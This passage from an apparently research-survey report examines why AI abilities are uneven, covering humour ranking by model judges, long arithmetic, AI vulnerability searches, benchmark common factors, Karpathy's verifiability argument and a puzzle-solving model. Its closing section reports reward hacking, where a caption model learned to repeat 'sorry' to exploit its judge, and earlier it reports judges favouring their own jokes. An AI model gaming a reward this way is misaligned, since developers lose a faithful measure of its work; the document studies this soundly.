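| Qwen 3 32B | 976.9 | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 761.0 | 21.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 537.4 | 6.5% |

A shorter version of the tournament mainly compares models with similar ratings. It needs about a third as many comparisons and ranked the same models first, eighth and ninth as the full version did.

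Ajayi and Mitra chose comparisons because asking a model for a score had failed. In one trial, the model rated four aspects of each joke from 1 to 5, and a program combined the ratings into a total out of 100. The total was exactly 70 for 88.5% of the jokes. When asked for a single score from 1 to 20, the model gave 82.7% of them a score between 13 and 16.

The researchers rejected some language models as judges because the models favoured their own jokes. In a small trial with five headlines, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each chose their own joke in 87.5% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of bias in GPT-5, because Llama also preferred GPT-5's jokes 84% of the time. The evidence is stronger for Gemini, because Llama preferred its jokes only 62.6% of the time.

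### Agreement between model judges and people

To check the ranking, Ajayi and Mitra had a second model, Qwen 2.5 72B, repeat every comparison. The two judges' rankings of the nine models differed in the order of only two of the 36 possible pairs, a Kendall correlation of 0.889, where 1 means an identical order. Over all 25,200 comparisons, including a second set of prompts, the judges chose the same joke 82.9% of the time.

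This agreement is partly due to the researchers trying several models as judges and keeping two that gave consistent results. The rankings also hide disagreement about individual jokes, because random errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of headlines. If both judges share a bias, such as a preference for longer jokes, it would remain in the rankings.

Three people then judged 90 pairs from the tournament, many of them closely matched. Ajayi and Mitra measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

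α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is how often the raters actually disagreed, and Dₑ is how often they would disagree by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 normally means agreement no better than chance. The three people had an alpha of 0.416. Adding Llama raised it to 0.432, so Llama seemed to agree with people about as well as they agreed with one another.

These values probably overstate the agreement. The researchers recorded each vote as the name of the winning model, out of nine models. If all nine names were equally common, two votes drawn at random from the whole set would differ about 8/9 of the time. But each rater chose between only two jokes, so two raters choosing at random would disagree on a pair only half the time. Random choices would therefore give an alpha of 1 − (1/2)/(8/9), or about 0.44. An alpha of 0.416 is compatible with almost no shared taste on these pairs.

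Simple percentages from a related paper, *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), are consistent with this. Three people judged 60 pairs of good jokes and all agreed on 31.7% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Llama matched the individual votes 52.4% of the time and the group's overall choice 58.3% of the time, or on about 35 of the 60 pairs. Random guessing would match the group's choice at least that often about one time in eight.

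People still agree about some jokes. The Oogiri raters gave an average of 2.56 to the answers that website users had liked most and 1.23 to those they had liked least. Taste differs most when two jokes are about equally good, and jokes from the leading models are now often compared in such pairs.

Model judges also make mistakes that people don't. Sakabe and colleagues had the models rate the same Oogiri answers as the Japanese raters.

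| Answer | People's rating | GPT-4.1's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| Human, for a different prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.90 |
| GPT-4.1, serious | 0.98 | 1.40 |

GPT-4.1 could distinguish jokes from serious answers, but it barely distinguished the best human answers from the worst. It rated some answers highly even though they were unrelated to the prompt, and it rated the models' jokes above the best human ones. Funniness was most strongly linked to novelty in the models' ratings and to empathy in people's. The correlation between the models' funniness ratings and people's was only 0.17 to 0.27. Asking the models for scores may explain some of this, since scores were also unreliable in HumorRank's trials.

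Fettach, Bied and colleagues had five leading language models play Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest card. Over 9,894 rounds, the models picked from the same kind of ten-card selections as human players. They matched people's choices more often than chance would, but they agreed with one another much more than with people, partly because they favoured cards in certain positions. Two models can therefore agree on which joke is funniest without either having a human sense of humour.

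Agrawal and Mamidi compared jokes by Qwen3 models of five sizes on 50 themes. A model judge ranked them exactly by size, largest first. Human raters found no significant difference overall, although they preferred the largest model on the themes where they agreed with one another. The length of the jokes and the order they appeared in also influenced the model judge much more than they influenced people. A model judge's ranking may reflect a real difference in humour, but it can also exaggerate a small one.

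### Training on one comedian's jokes

HumorGen-7B, the small model that came fourth in the table above, is Ajayi and Mitra's own. To train it, they had two larger models write 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, using six comic characters such as a cynic and an absurdist. Llama 3.3 70B ranked the jokes, and they trained HumorGen on the top ten for each prompt. Llama was also the main judge in HumorRank, so HumorGen had in effect been trained on its main judge's preferences. Qwen 2.5 72B ranked HumorGen similarly high, but it isn't fully independent either, because a smaller Qwen 2.5 model had written 45% of the training jokes.

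Ajayi and Mitra also trained versions of HumorGen to write out their reasoning before the joke. This usually lowered their rank, although one version did better with Qwen as the judge. The researchers think the models learned to explain a joke instead of telling it.

When the researchers trained HumorGen further on 998 jokes by the stand-up comedian Shaun Eli, its rating fell from 1083.9 to 653.1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the original version should win about 92% of comparisons with the new one.

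Ajayi and Mitra explain that stand-up jokes depend on live delivery and work less well in writing. The jokes also came from a page on Eli's website called "Expired Comedy", so many may have been about old news and of little help in writing about new headlines. The extra training also moved HumorGen away from the style that Llama had selected, which may have lowered its ratings because the judges were models. People might also have preferred the original version, but by a much smaller margin.

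## How the tests differ in retries, tools and human comparison

Some tests of vulnerability discovery, arithmetic and humour gave a model a thousand attempts and a debugger, while others asked it a single question and required an immediate answer. These differences may explain some of the contrast between the three abilities. The table compares one main test, or group of tests, from each of the six bodies of evidence.

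| Test | What the checker decides | Checker | Attempts | Tools | Success | People for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's search of OpenBSD | Whether a flaw is real | Crash detector, then experts | About 1,000 runs | Source code, running program, debugger | At least one serious flaw | None |
| curl scan, May 2026 | Whether a flaw threatens security | The model, then curl's maintainers | One scan | Source code | Maintainers accept the report | None |
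| Long addition | Whether the sum is right | Program | One per sum | None, except code for one model | Every digit right | None |
| Four-digit multiplication | Whether the product is right | Program | One per problem | None | Every digit right | None |
| Repeated jokes | Whether two jokes are the same | Researchers | 1,000 requests | None | Many different jokes | None |
| Funniness | How funny a joke is | Human raters | One to 20 jokes per task | None | A high average rating | Online workers, contest players, professional writers |

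Only the tests of funniness and the ARTEMIS study included people, and the ten professionals in ARTEMIS were breaking into a network, not searching source code. So no direct comparison supports either half of the claim that models match experts at finding flaws but add worse than schoolchildren. Bie and colleagues write that AI systems can outperform experts on advanced tasks but "fail to keep pace with kindergartners" on simple ones. They tested no children, and kindergartners cannot add two 50-digit numbers. Their point is stronger for short sums, because they report that models sometimes get two- or three-digit additions wrong.

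### One success in many attempts

In a search for vulnerabilities, a failed attempt costs money but doesn't spoil the result. Suppose that each attempt has a probability p of finding a flaw, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one tells you nothing about the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 26% in 100 attempts and 95% in 1,000.

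In a sum, one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. The chance of success is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of a mistake at each step and n is the number of steps. Bie and colleagues used this formula for carries. If p is again 0.3%, a model will get 86% of 50-step calculations right, 74% of 100-step calculations and only 5% of 1,000-step ones. A 0.3% error rate per step can therefore make a model do badly at long calculations, even though a model that fails 99.7% of the time can do very well in a search.

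Anthropic ran Mythos Preview once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points, which gives some idea of how it performs without retries. About 8.5% of the runs (595) produced crashes at the two lowest grades, and about 0.14% (ten) achieved complete control. Nobody knows how many of the starting points could have led to a flaw, so these percentages aren't accuracy scores. If only 600 could have, 595 would be a nearly perfect result. In an addition test, every question has a correct answer, so every failure counts against the model.

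Retries also help only if a checker can pick out the successful attempt. Carlini and colleagues report that they had not yet seen a false positive in FFmpeg, because AddressSanitizer detects memory errors so reliably. If each attempt had a 0.3% chance of success and the checker wrongly accepted 1% of failures, 1,000 attempts would produce about three real reports and ten false ones.

The May scan of curl had no crash detector, and the maintainers accepted only one of the five flaws that the model called confirmed.

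A reliable checker would make retries pointless for sums, because a calculator checks an answer by working out the sum, which leaves nothing for the model to do. A software flaw is much harder to find than to check. It may take a thousand runs to find an input that crashes a program, but only seconds to confirm the crash.

A model could get more sums right without a calculator by trying each one several times and giving the most common answer. If it gets a sum right 60% of the time and its wrong answers are all different, the right answer will appear at least twice in five attempts, and so be the most common, 91% of the time. The benefit would be smaller if the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Google's test counted only one attempt per sum.

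### Why repeated attempts are not independent

The 95% figure is idealised because it treats the attempts as independent, when they all come from the same model. If the model doesn't recognise a certain kind of flaw, its thousandth attempt will probably miss it for the same reason as the first. For example, the chance of finding a flaw might be 0.6% per attempt for half of all programs and zero for the other half. The average would still be 0.3%, but 1,000 attempts would succeed on only about 50% of programs, and further attempts would hardly help.

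Experience with curl suggests that AI tools may share some of these limits. Stenberg wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that these tools find new examples of familiar kinds of error, and that none had yet reported a new kind of vulnerability in curl.

Anthropic's researchers had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. They then gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with the highest-rated ones. The chance of success therefore varied from run to run and probably fell as the search reached lower-rated files, so no single value of p describes it.

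A word test illustrates how similar repeated attempts can be. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) used the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten words that are as different in meaning as possible. GPT-5.4 ranked first among 55 models, yet it used "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists and only 98 different words out of a possible 400.

The same paper compared five pretrained models with versions that their developers had trained to follow instructions. This training raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4 but reduced the number of different words across 40 lists from 296 to 97. The results show that a model can do very well on one attempt and gain little from the next 39, but the figures can't be applied to vulnerability searches because word lists are very different from software.

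### Choosing the best of many jokes

Writing jokes is partly like searching for software flaws, because a model can easily write 50 and needs only one to be good. Choosing that one is hard, because no program can detect a funny joke as reliably as AddressSanitizer detects a memory error.

As with the memes, the best of 50 jokes will typically be about 2.25 standard deviations above the average. A selector can be sure of picking it only if its ratings match the audience's exactly. If the two sets of ratings have a correlation of r, the expected gain falls to r × 2.25 standard deviations. In the Oogiri study, language models' ratings correlated with people's at between 0.17 and 0.27. With r at 0.2, the expected gain would be 0.45 standard deviations, a fifth of the gain from perfect selection.

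This may help explain why a SemEval system that chose among 50 candidates only tied with a plain prompt. Repetition also makes generating more candidates less useful. Most of the jokes ChatGPT told in 2023 came from the same 25, so 50 separate requests would have produced far fewer than 50 different jokes.

Judging vulnerability reports is also partly subjective, because maintainers have to decide which bugs threaten security. They can use documentation and written criteria, so their decisions are much less subjective than a choice between two jokes. Even so, a thousand retries would be much less useful if each report took maintainers several hours to review.

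### How much unevenness remains under equal conditions

A fair comparison gives the model and the person the same help. A model's direct answer corresponds roughly to mental arithmetic, written reasoning to pen and paper, and running code to using a calculator.

With a calculator, people and models should both add well. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, its few remaining mistakes were ones people also make, such as miscopying the result. Without any help, models probably do better than people. Few people can multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, while GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of such products right when answering directly.

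People with pen and paper may still be better at long sums. A careful person who made a mistake in one column out of 500 would get about 90% of 50-digit sums right, though slowly. But that error rate is only a guess, because none of the arithmetic studies gave people the same problems. Google's researchers asked for just the answer, so their test doesn't show how well the models would have done if they had written out every column.

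Equal conditions also narrow the gap in humour. In the Oogiri study, human answers with an average number of votes are a fairer comparison for a model's single attempt than the most popular ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.76 points behind the most popular answers but 0.11 behind the average ones. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were still 0.29 and 0.41 points behind the average answers.

For vulnerabilities, no such comparison between Mythos Preview and experts exists.

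Much of the contrast between the three abilities would therefore probably disappear under equal conditions, mainly because the models would look better at arithmetic. The clearest remaining weaknesses would be occasional mistakes on easy questions and a tendency to repeat the same jokes. But equal conditions don't matter to someone who asks a chatbot to add up a bill and needs the right total, whether or not a person could work it out mentally. Bie and colleagues also argue that an intelligent system's accuracy shouldn't depend much on how a question is worded, as long as its meaning is clear.

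### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is how well someone uses it on a particular occasion. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. When psychologists test whether children understand that another person can believe something false, a child might fail only because the question was confusing. Similarly, a model might fail because of how its text is split into tokens or because it has to answer in an unfamiliar format. The textbook also cites Lampinen, who pointed out that people in experiments often get instructions and practice, while models get neither.

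van Duijn and colleagues warn against two opposite mistakes. One is anthropomorphism, or seeing human-like abilities in a model's output too readily. The other is what the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf call anthropocentric bias. This can mean dismissing an ability because a model doesn't use it in a human way, or holding models to standards that people wouldn't meet either.

Adding 100-digit numbers without a mistake may be one such standard. Another is arithmetic in base 9, which counts in nines instead of tens. According to the textbook, models do much worse on this than on ordinary arithmetic, but most people probably would too. The standard for vulnerability searches, on the other hand, is generous, because models can start afresh a thousand times and read hundreds of files at once, which a person can't do.

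Some models fail because they never learned the method. The small network that Bai and colleagues trained only on problems and answers hadn't learned to multiply, although its design would have allowed it to. By contrast, a model that multiplies correctly when it writes out the steps but not when it answers directly can carry out the method, but only when it has somewhere to store the intermediate results.

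The distinction between ability and performance is useless if every failure can be excused as "only performance". Researchers can avoid this by deciding in advance what help, such as written steps or a clearer format, should be enough for a model to show an ability. If the model still fails with that help, they should conclude that it lacks the ability.

Researchers also have to decide whether a model and its tools count as one system. Van Duijn and colleagues compare this with extended cognition, a view in philosophy on which a notebook that someone reliably consults can be part of their memory. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Python code it runs could together count as a system that can add. Outsiders can't always tell whether they are testing a model alone or a model with tools. Bai and colleagues note that some commercial models that multiply correctly may be using tools.

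### Evidence that abilities rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, usually do well on others too, which one might not expect if their abilities were very uneven. Epoch AI, a research group, compared how models ranked on 15 benchmarks. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when the models rank in the same order on two benchmarks and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields.

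Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published after the release of Gemini 3, looked for a common factor behind models' benchmark scores. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight, so models that did well on one tended to do well on the others.

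Other studies found an even stronger common factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that it explained 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks. When people take a range of mental tests, a common factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation, so by this measure models' abilities are more closely linked than people's.

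Some of this is an effect of time, because newer models tend to beat older ones at almost everything. Similarly, children aged 5 to 15 with bigger feet read better, because foot size and reading ability both increase with age. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark with results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on nearly any test.

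Krakauer reduced this problem by analysing each period separately. On four benchmarks, the common factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared. This could mean models are becoming more specialised, but the later period included only four models, too few to confirm it.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, an August 2026 study, measured each model's relative strengths and weaknesses as well as its overall ability. It tested six models from Google and OpenAI on about 19,500 questions. Two language models had rated how much each question required various abilities, which the researchers combined into eight broad ones. The researchers estimated each model's level in all eight from its pattern of right and wrong answers.

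On the study's logarithmic scale, the six models' overall levels ranged from about 2.6 to 3.7. The differences between abilities were much larger. The models averaged 5.59 for general knowledge, 1.99 for planning actions and 0.29 for object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight). All six had similar strengths and weaknesses, though Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 in planning, while the next-best model reached only 2.37.

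The researchers didn't test people on the questions or assume that equal ratings for different abilities meant equal difficulty, so the low score for object permanence doesn't mean that models are further below people in that ability than in the others. Some of the pattern of scores that the models share could come from how the ratings were made. The finding that one model was ahead of another in planning is more reliable, because both models answered questions with the same ratings.

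### Why a common factor can coexist with large gaps

A common factor describes how models differ from one another, but unevenness, as used here, depends on how models compare with people. In this invented example, the average person scores 50 on both tests.

| Model | Coding test | Joke test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10 |
| B | 80 | 20 |
| C | 90 | 30 |

The coding and joke tests rank the models identically, and a single factor explains all the variation between the models. Yet every model is well above the average person at coding and well below at jokes. Principal component analysis can't detect this gap because it first subtracts each test's average across the models, but the jaggedness index would, because it compares each score with people's scores.

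Even if a common factor explains 75% of the variation in scores between models, a model's score on a typical benchmark will still differ from what the factor predicts by about half a standard deviation. Epoch AI found a weaker second factor, only borderline significant, which it called "Claudiness" because Claude models scored highest on it. These models were relatively good at working through tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics.

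Average scores also hide gaps within a single skill. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error, where a small change in wording or format can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Addition has such holes too. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tested three versions of a model on several kinds of sum. The versions got 96.8% to 100% right when a carry ran through every column, but 65.6% to 73.8% right when the digits only suggested a long run of carries.

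The common factor also covers only what the benchmarks measure. The benchmarks with the most weight in Epoch AI's analysis mainly test science, coding, mathematics and reasoning, not jokes or long sums, so we can't judge from a model's overall score whether the model is funny.

The common factor is a better argument that today's weaknesses are temporary. If most abilities keep improving together, models may eventually outperform people even on the models' weakest tasks, as some apparently already do in direct four-digit multiplication.

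How soon that happens depends partly on why the scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives all the scores, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, though Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent one.

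Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they haven't seen in training, to see whether their general scores predict the results. Outsiders will find it hard to identify such tasks because they don't know what the training included. Sums of freshly generated 100-digit numbers and human-rated jokes about random pairs of words would be reasonable candidates.

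## Whether training on checkable tasks explains the pattern

In Epoch AI's hypothetical "contingent" world, models' abilities rise together only because developers work on many of them at once, so skills that are hard to train should fall behind. Andrej Karpathy explains uneven capability with a theory about which skills are hard to train.

### Karpathy's argument and verifier's law

In *Verifiability*, an essay from November 2025, Karpathy argues that in the 1980s, the best sign that computers could take over a job was that somebody could write down exact rules for it, as with typing, bookkeeping or calculating by hand. Neural networks don't need such rules, because developers choose a measure of success and training adjusts the network's weights to score better on it. Karpathy therefore thinks the best sign today is that a computer can check the results.

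A model can practise a task when a computer can check the results. The model must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for the good ones. Mathematics problems with known answers and programs with tests meet these conditions. For other tasks, developers have to rely on imitation, which Karpathy considers weaker, or hope that skills learned elsewhere carry over. Models should therefore improve quickly at checkable tasks, possibly surpassing the best human experts, and more slowly at creative work, strategy and common sense.

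The argument's main strength is that it explains why the gaps look so odd to people. A task's difficulty for people has little to do with whether a program can check the result, so a model trained this way could master some very hard tasks and still fail at easy ones.

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, had made a similar argument in July 2025. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly confirm a solution. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing in advance, for example by writing an answer key or good tests for a program.

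Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train. The table applies them to the three abilities, using evidence from earlier sections.

| Property | Memory error in software | Long sum | Joke |
|---|---|---|---|
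| People agree on what counts as good | Yes, for the crash itself | Yes | Only partly |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it takes a person |
| Many answers can be checked at once | Yes | Yes | Only with many people or a model as judge |
| The check matches real quality | Yes for the crash, less so for the threat to security | Yes | Poorly, if a program does it |
| Answers can be ranked | Yes, by how serious the crash is | Yes, by how many digits are right | Yes, but people often disagree |

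Long sums have all five properties. Wei notes that adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. That matters to someone checking a sum by hand, but hardly to a developer, whose computer can produce the right answers almost instantly.

As evidence for the law, Wei points out that most proposed benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also notes that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular. The list of solved benchmarks therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks, so it can't show that AI does worse on them.

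Easy checking can also help after training. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions to a problem, tests them and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller ones. The system only needed a good answer to that problem, not a method that worked on others. A crash detector similarly helped Claude Mythos Preview find software flaws by picking out the few successful runs from many failures. Some of the model's success may therefore be due to easy checking during the search rather than to its training.

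### What developers choose to train

In 2026 Karpathy added that a task also has to be worth training a model on. Willison quotes an April post in which Karpathy gives two reasons for the rapid progress in coding and finding vulnerabilities. The first is that these tasks have clear, checkable rewards, whereas writing is much harder to judge. The second is that they are worth more to business customers, so the largest share of a developer's staff works on them.

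Karpathy's post contrasted ChatGPT's voice mode, which got very simple questions wrong, with a coding model that could work for an hour on a large program. Willison points out that voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. Some of the apparent unevenness therefore comes from comparing two different models that share a brand name.

A better example involves a single model. In a post from 30 April, which traeai reproduces, Karpathy asks how the same model can reorganise a program of 100,000 lines and then advise someone to walk to a car wash to wash their car. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* discusses a version in which the car wash is 50 metres away. Walking that far would be sensible, except that the car has to be there. Karpathy answers that laboratories choose tasks for reinforcement learning according to expected revenue, and that models do badly on tasks left out.

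The car-wash question is easy to check, since a program only has to look for the word "drive". Ease of checking alone can't explain why a model gets it wrong, so the explanation has to depend on the economic part of the argument.

A summary of an interview with Karpathy, reposted by MarketNews, combines these ideas in a rough formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

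Because the factors are multiplied, a skill would stay weak if any of them were very low, even if the skill were easy to check. The summary gives GPT-4's improvement at chess as an example of how much a skill can depend on what a laboratory emphasises in training.

Nobody could calculate this formula, because its factors have no units and they overlap, since laboratories give more attention to tasks that are worth more money. It is also too easy to fit to any result. If a model is bad at a checkable task, one can always say that the laboratory gave the task too little attention, and outsiders can't see the training data to check. The original argument was riskier, and therefore more informative, because it predicted that models would improve rapidly at checkable tasks. To test the newer version, a laboratory would have to publish which tasks it had trained on before others measured the results.

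Laboratories have put more effort into this kind of training. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute major gains in the second half of 2025 to more computing power for reinforcement learning, and report that laboratories were focused on adding more. The more of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, the more the choice of training tasks should matter.

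### Finding vulnerabilities as a by-product of coding

Vulnerability discovery fits Karpathy's argument best. Programs can be restarted, each attempt takes little computing, and a crash detector can give the reward. Yet Anthropic says that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for this work. If so, the model's skills carried over from related tasks, which Karpathy's essay treats as a matter of luck.

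The two accounts are easy to reconcile if the skills are similar enough. Anthropic adds that the same improvements made the model better at both exploiting and repairing flaws. Repairing code is an ordinary programming task that developers can reward automatically by running tests on the repaired program. To repair a memory error, a model has to work out which input causes it and why, which is also most of the work of finding one. Finding flaws would therefore be similar to ordinary coding, and much more similar to it than writing jokes is.

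The word "explicitly" also allows for incidental training. Anthropic hasn't published a list of the model's training tasks, and they may have included many bugs that happened to be vulnerabilities. The statement is good evidence that the company didn't set out to build a security specialist, but it doesn't establish how much relevant practice the model had.

The reports to curl also test Karpathy's argument. OSS Scanner was good at finding faulty code, which a program can often confirm, but poor at judging whether the fault threatened anyone, which is harder to check and takes knowledge of how people use the software. Karpathy's argument predicts this difference, although curl's stricter rules account for some of it.

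### Why checkable sums can still go wrong

Arithmetic is the hardest case to explain by training on checkable tasks. A sum is easier to check than a software flaw, but leading models from 2025 made mistakes in long addition, and even GPT-5.5 gets a few four-digit products wrong when it answers directly.

One reply is that laboratories have little reason to train a skill that a calculator already provides. Karpathy's essay supports this, since human calculators were among the workers ordinary computers replaced because their job followed exact rules. A developer who wants correct sums can teach a model to run a short program, which works for numbers of any length. Models would then do badly at mental arithmetic for the same reason they do badly on the car-wash question, which is that the answers are easy to check but training on them earns little.

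This reply is plausible, but recent progress doesn't fit it neatly. GPT-5.5 did far better than GPT-5.2 at multiplying four-digit numbers directly. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI trained the newer model for this. If it did, it apparently thought the skill was worth some effort after all. If not, the improvement came from changes made for other purposes, and a skill can improve a lot without a reward of its own.

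Another reply is that the network itself is the obstacle. The more defensible version of this claim is that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training often fails to find them. The strongest version, that no such weights exist, is wrong, at least for short numbers. Bai and colleagues' two-layer network learned four-digit multiplication once they changed how they trained it, and Rivadeneira Quintero's coding agent gave small models extra components that added 30-digit numbers correctly in every test.

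Reinforcement learning can fail to find them too, even with a perfect checker. In one common method, called GRPO, a model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and training strengthens those that earn more than the group's average. If all the attempts earn the same reward, none stands out and the model learns nothing from that group. Suppose that each of n attempts has a chance p of being right and that the reward is all or nothing. The chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is:

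P(mixed group) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts per group and a 30% success rate, 94% of groups contain both right and wrong answers, which the model needs in order to learn from them. If the model succeeds only 0.1% of the time, that share drops to 0.8%. The share is also 0.8% for a model that is right 99.9% of the time, which may be one reason rare mistakes on easy questions are so persistent. Developers can partly get around this by giving credit for each correct digit or by choosing problems of medium difficulty, but they have to decide that the remaining errors are worth fixing.

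A reward for the correct total doesn't depend on how the model reached it. If the model may write out its working or run code, these are the easiest ways to earn the reward, so training will strengthen them. When a test requires direct answers, the model can't use the methods it has practised most. This explains much of the poor arithmetic and is consistent with Karpathy's argument, because models do add and multiply well in the conditions under which reinforcement learning normally takes place.

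### A puzzle model that fails on the easiest boards

Gaps can also appear without reinforcement learning. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, September 2026) describes a small language model trained from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until the tiles are in order.

Bhatia generated a million random starting boards and had a conventional program, the "teacher", solve each one. Each solution became a sequence of tokens in which the first 16 listed the starting board, each later token named the tile to move, and a full stop marked the end. The model learned to predict the next token, as a large model does in pretraining, and never received a reward for solving a puzzle.

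On 2,996 of 3,000 new boards, the model made exactly the same moves as the teacher. It solved two of the others by a different route and failed on the remaining two. It can't have succeeded by memorizing boards, because the puzzle has over ten trillion possible boards and the model had seen only a million as starting positions.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from being solved. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed when the board was already solved and it only had to write the full stop. The model gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so its confidence didn't indicate that they were wrong.

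The cause was the choice of training boards. Random boards are almost always well scrambled, and only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. A set of a million random boards has about a 72% chance of containing none of these, so the list of starting positions included almost no boards that are easy for people.

The model had in a sense encountered nearly solved boards a million times, because every solution passes through one just before its last move. But the sentences never showed those boards directly, and the model reached them only by following a long series of moves. When a puzzle began with such a board, the model couldn't use what it had learned, although a person who can finish a puzzle would have no trouble with it.

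The 15 puzzle meets all of Karpathy's conditions, and a simple program can check every move, but Bhatia's training didn't use any of this. The experiment therefore shows the difference between a task that developers could reward and one that they did reward. Karpathy's argument applies only to the second kind. The experiment also shows that a model trained by imitation may struggle with whatever is rare in its data, even if people find it easy. Long strings of digits are rare in ordinary text, so the same problem probably contributes to mistakes in long sums.

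It is hard to say how much this contributes to the pattern. Bhatia's model is tiny and was trained only on this puzzle, while a large model is trained on varied text and then goes through several more training stages. Somebody who knew about the gap could also add easy boards to the puzzle model's training set, but the developer of a large model first has to discover which easy questions are missing.

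### Rewarding a model for being funny

Jokes only partly fit Karpathy's argument. In March 2026 he said, according to the transcript from Versolexis, that models still tell the atoms joke because humour is "outside of the RL" (reinforcement learning) and nobody is optimising it. But preference tuning does reward models for their jokes, and that reward may favour familiar ones. Some of the repetition could therefore come from a poor reward rather than the lack of one.

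If the only problem were a missing reward, developers could build one. Lange (2026), in *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, tried this with captions for *New Yorker* cartoons. Lange first trained a small judge on people's ratings of captions from the magazine's contest, so that it could predict which of two captions people would find funnier. A Qwen3 model with four billion parameters then learned from highly rated human captions. Finally, it wrote its own captions and went through GRPO with this reward:

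r = αs + β(λ₁v + λ₂o)

Here s is the judge's score for funniness, v is relevance to the cartoon, and o is surprise. The other symbols are weights that Lange chose. Surprise is −log p, where p is the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the caption, so an unlikely caption gets a higher reward. This is the opposite of the familiarity bonus that Zhang and colleagues found in preference tuning. The combination follows a theory of humour in which a joke sets up something that doesn't fit and then resolves it unexpectedly.

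Lange showed 46 people 20 cartoons, each with one caption by a person, one by the model before reinforcement learning and one by the model afterwards. They ranked each cartoon's captions by how funny they were, which gave 920 rankings.

| Caption | Ranked funniest | Ranked least funny | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 66.4% | 12.6% | 1.46 |
| Model before reinforcement learning | 18.9% | 41.9% | 2.23 |
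| Model after reinforcement learning | 14.7% | 45.4% | 2.31 |

People did not find the model funnier after it trained with the reward. They preferred the earlier version in 51.8% of direct comparisons, which is close enough to half that it could be chance.

The training method worked. When Lange rewarded captions for exceeding a minimum length instead of for humour, the model's reward rose by 26% in 500 steps. With the humour reward, the result depended on how far each training step moved the weights. Small steps changed almost nothing, and more than 70% of the captions stayed identical. With larger steps, the model learned to write text that the judge overrated. Some versions wrote the same text, such as the word "sorry" repeated, for all 44 test cartoons, and the judge scored this above 44 different, natural captions.

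This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. Lange tried to prevent it by adding nonsense captions, scored zero, to the judge's training data. The judge learned to recognise those examples almost perfectly, but its accuracy on human captions fell from 81.4% to 62.4%, and it still ranked the repeated "sorry" above real captions.

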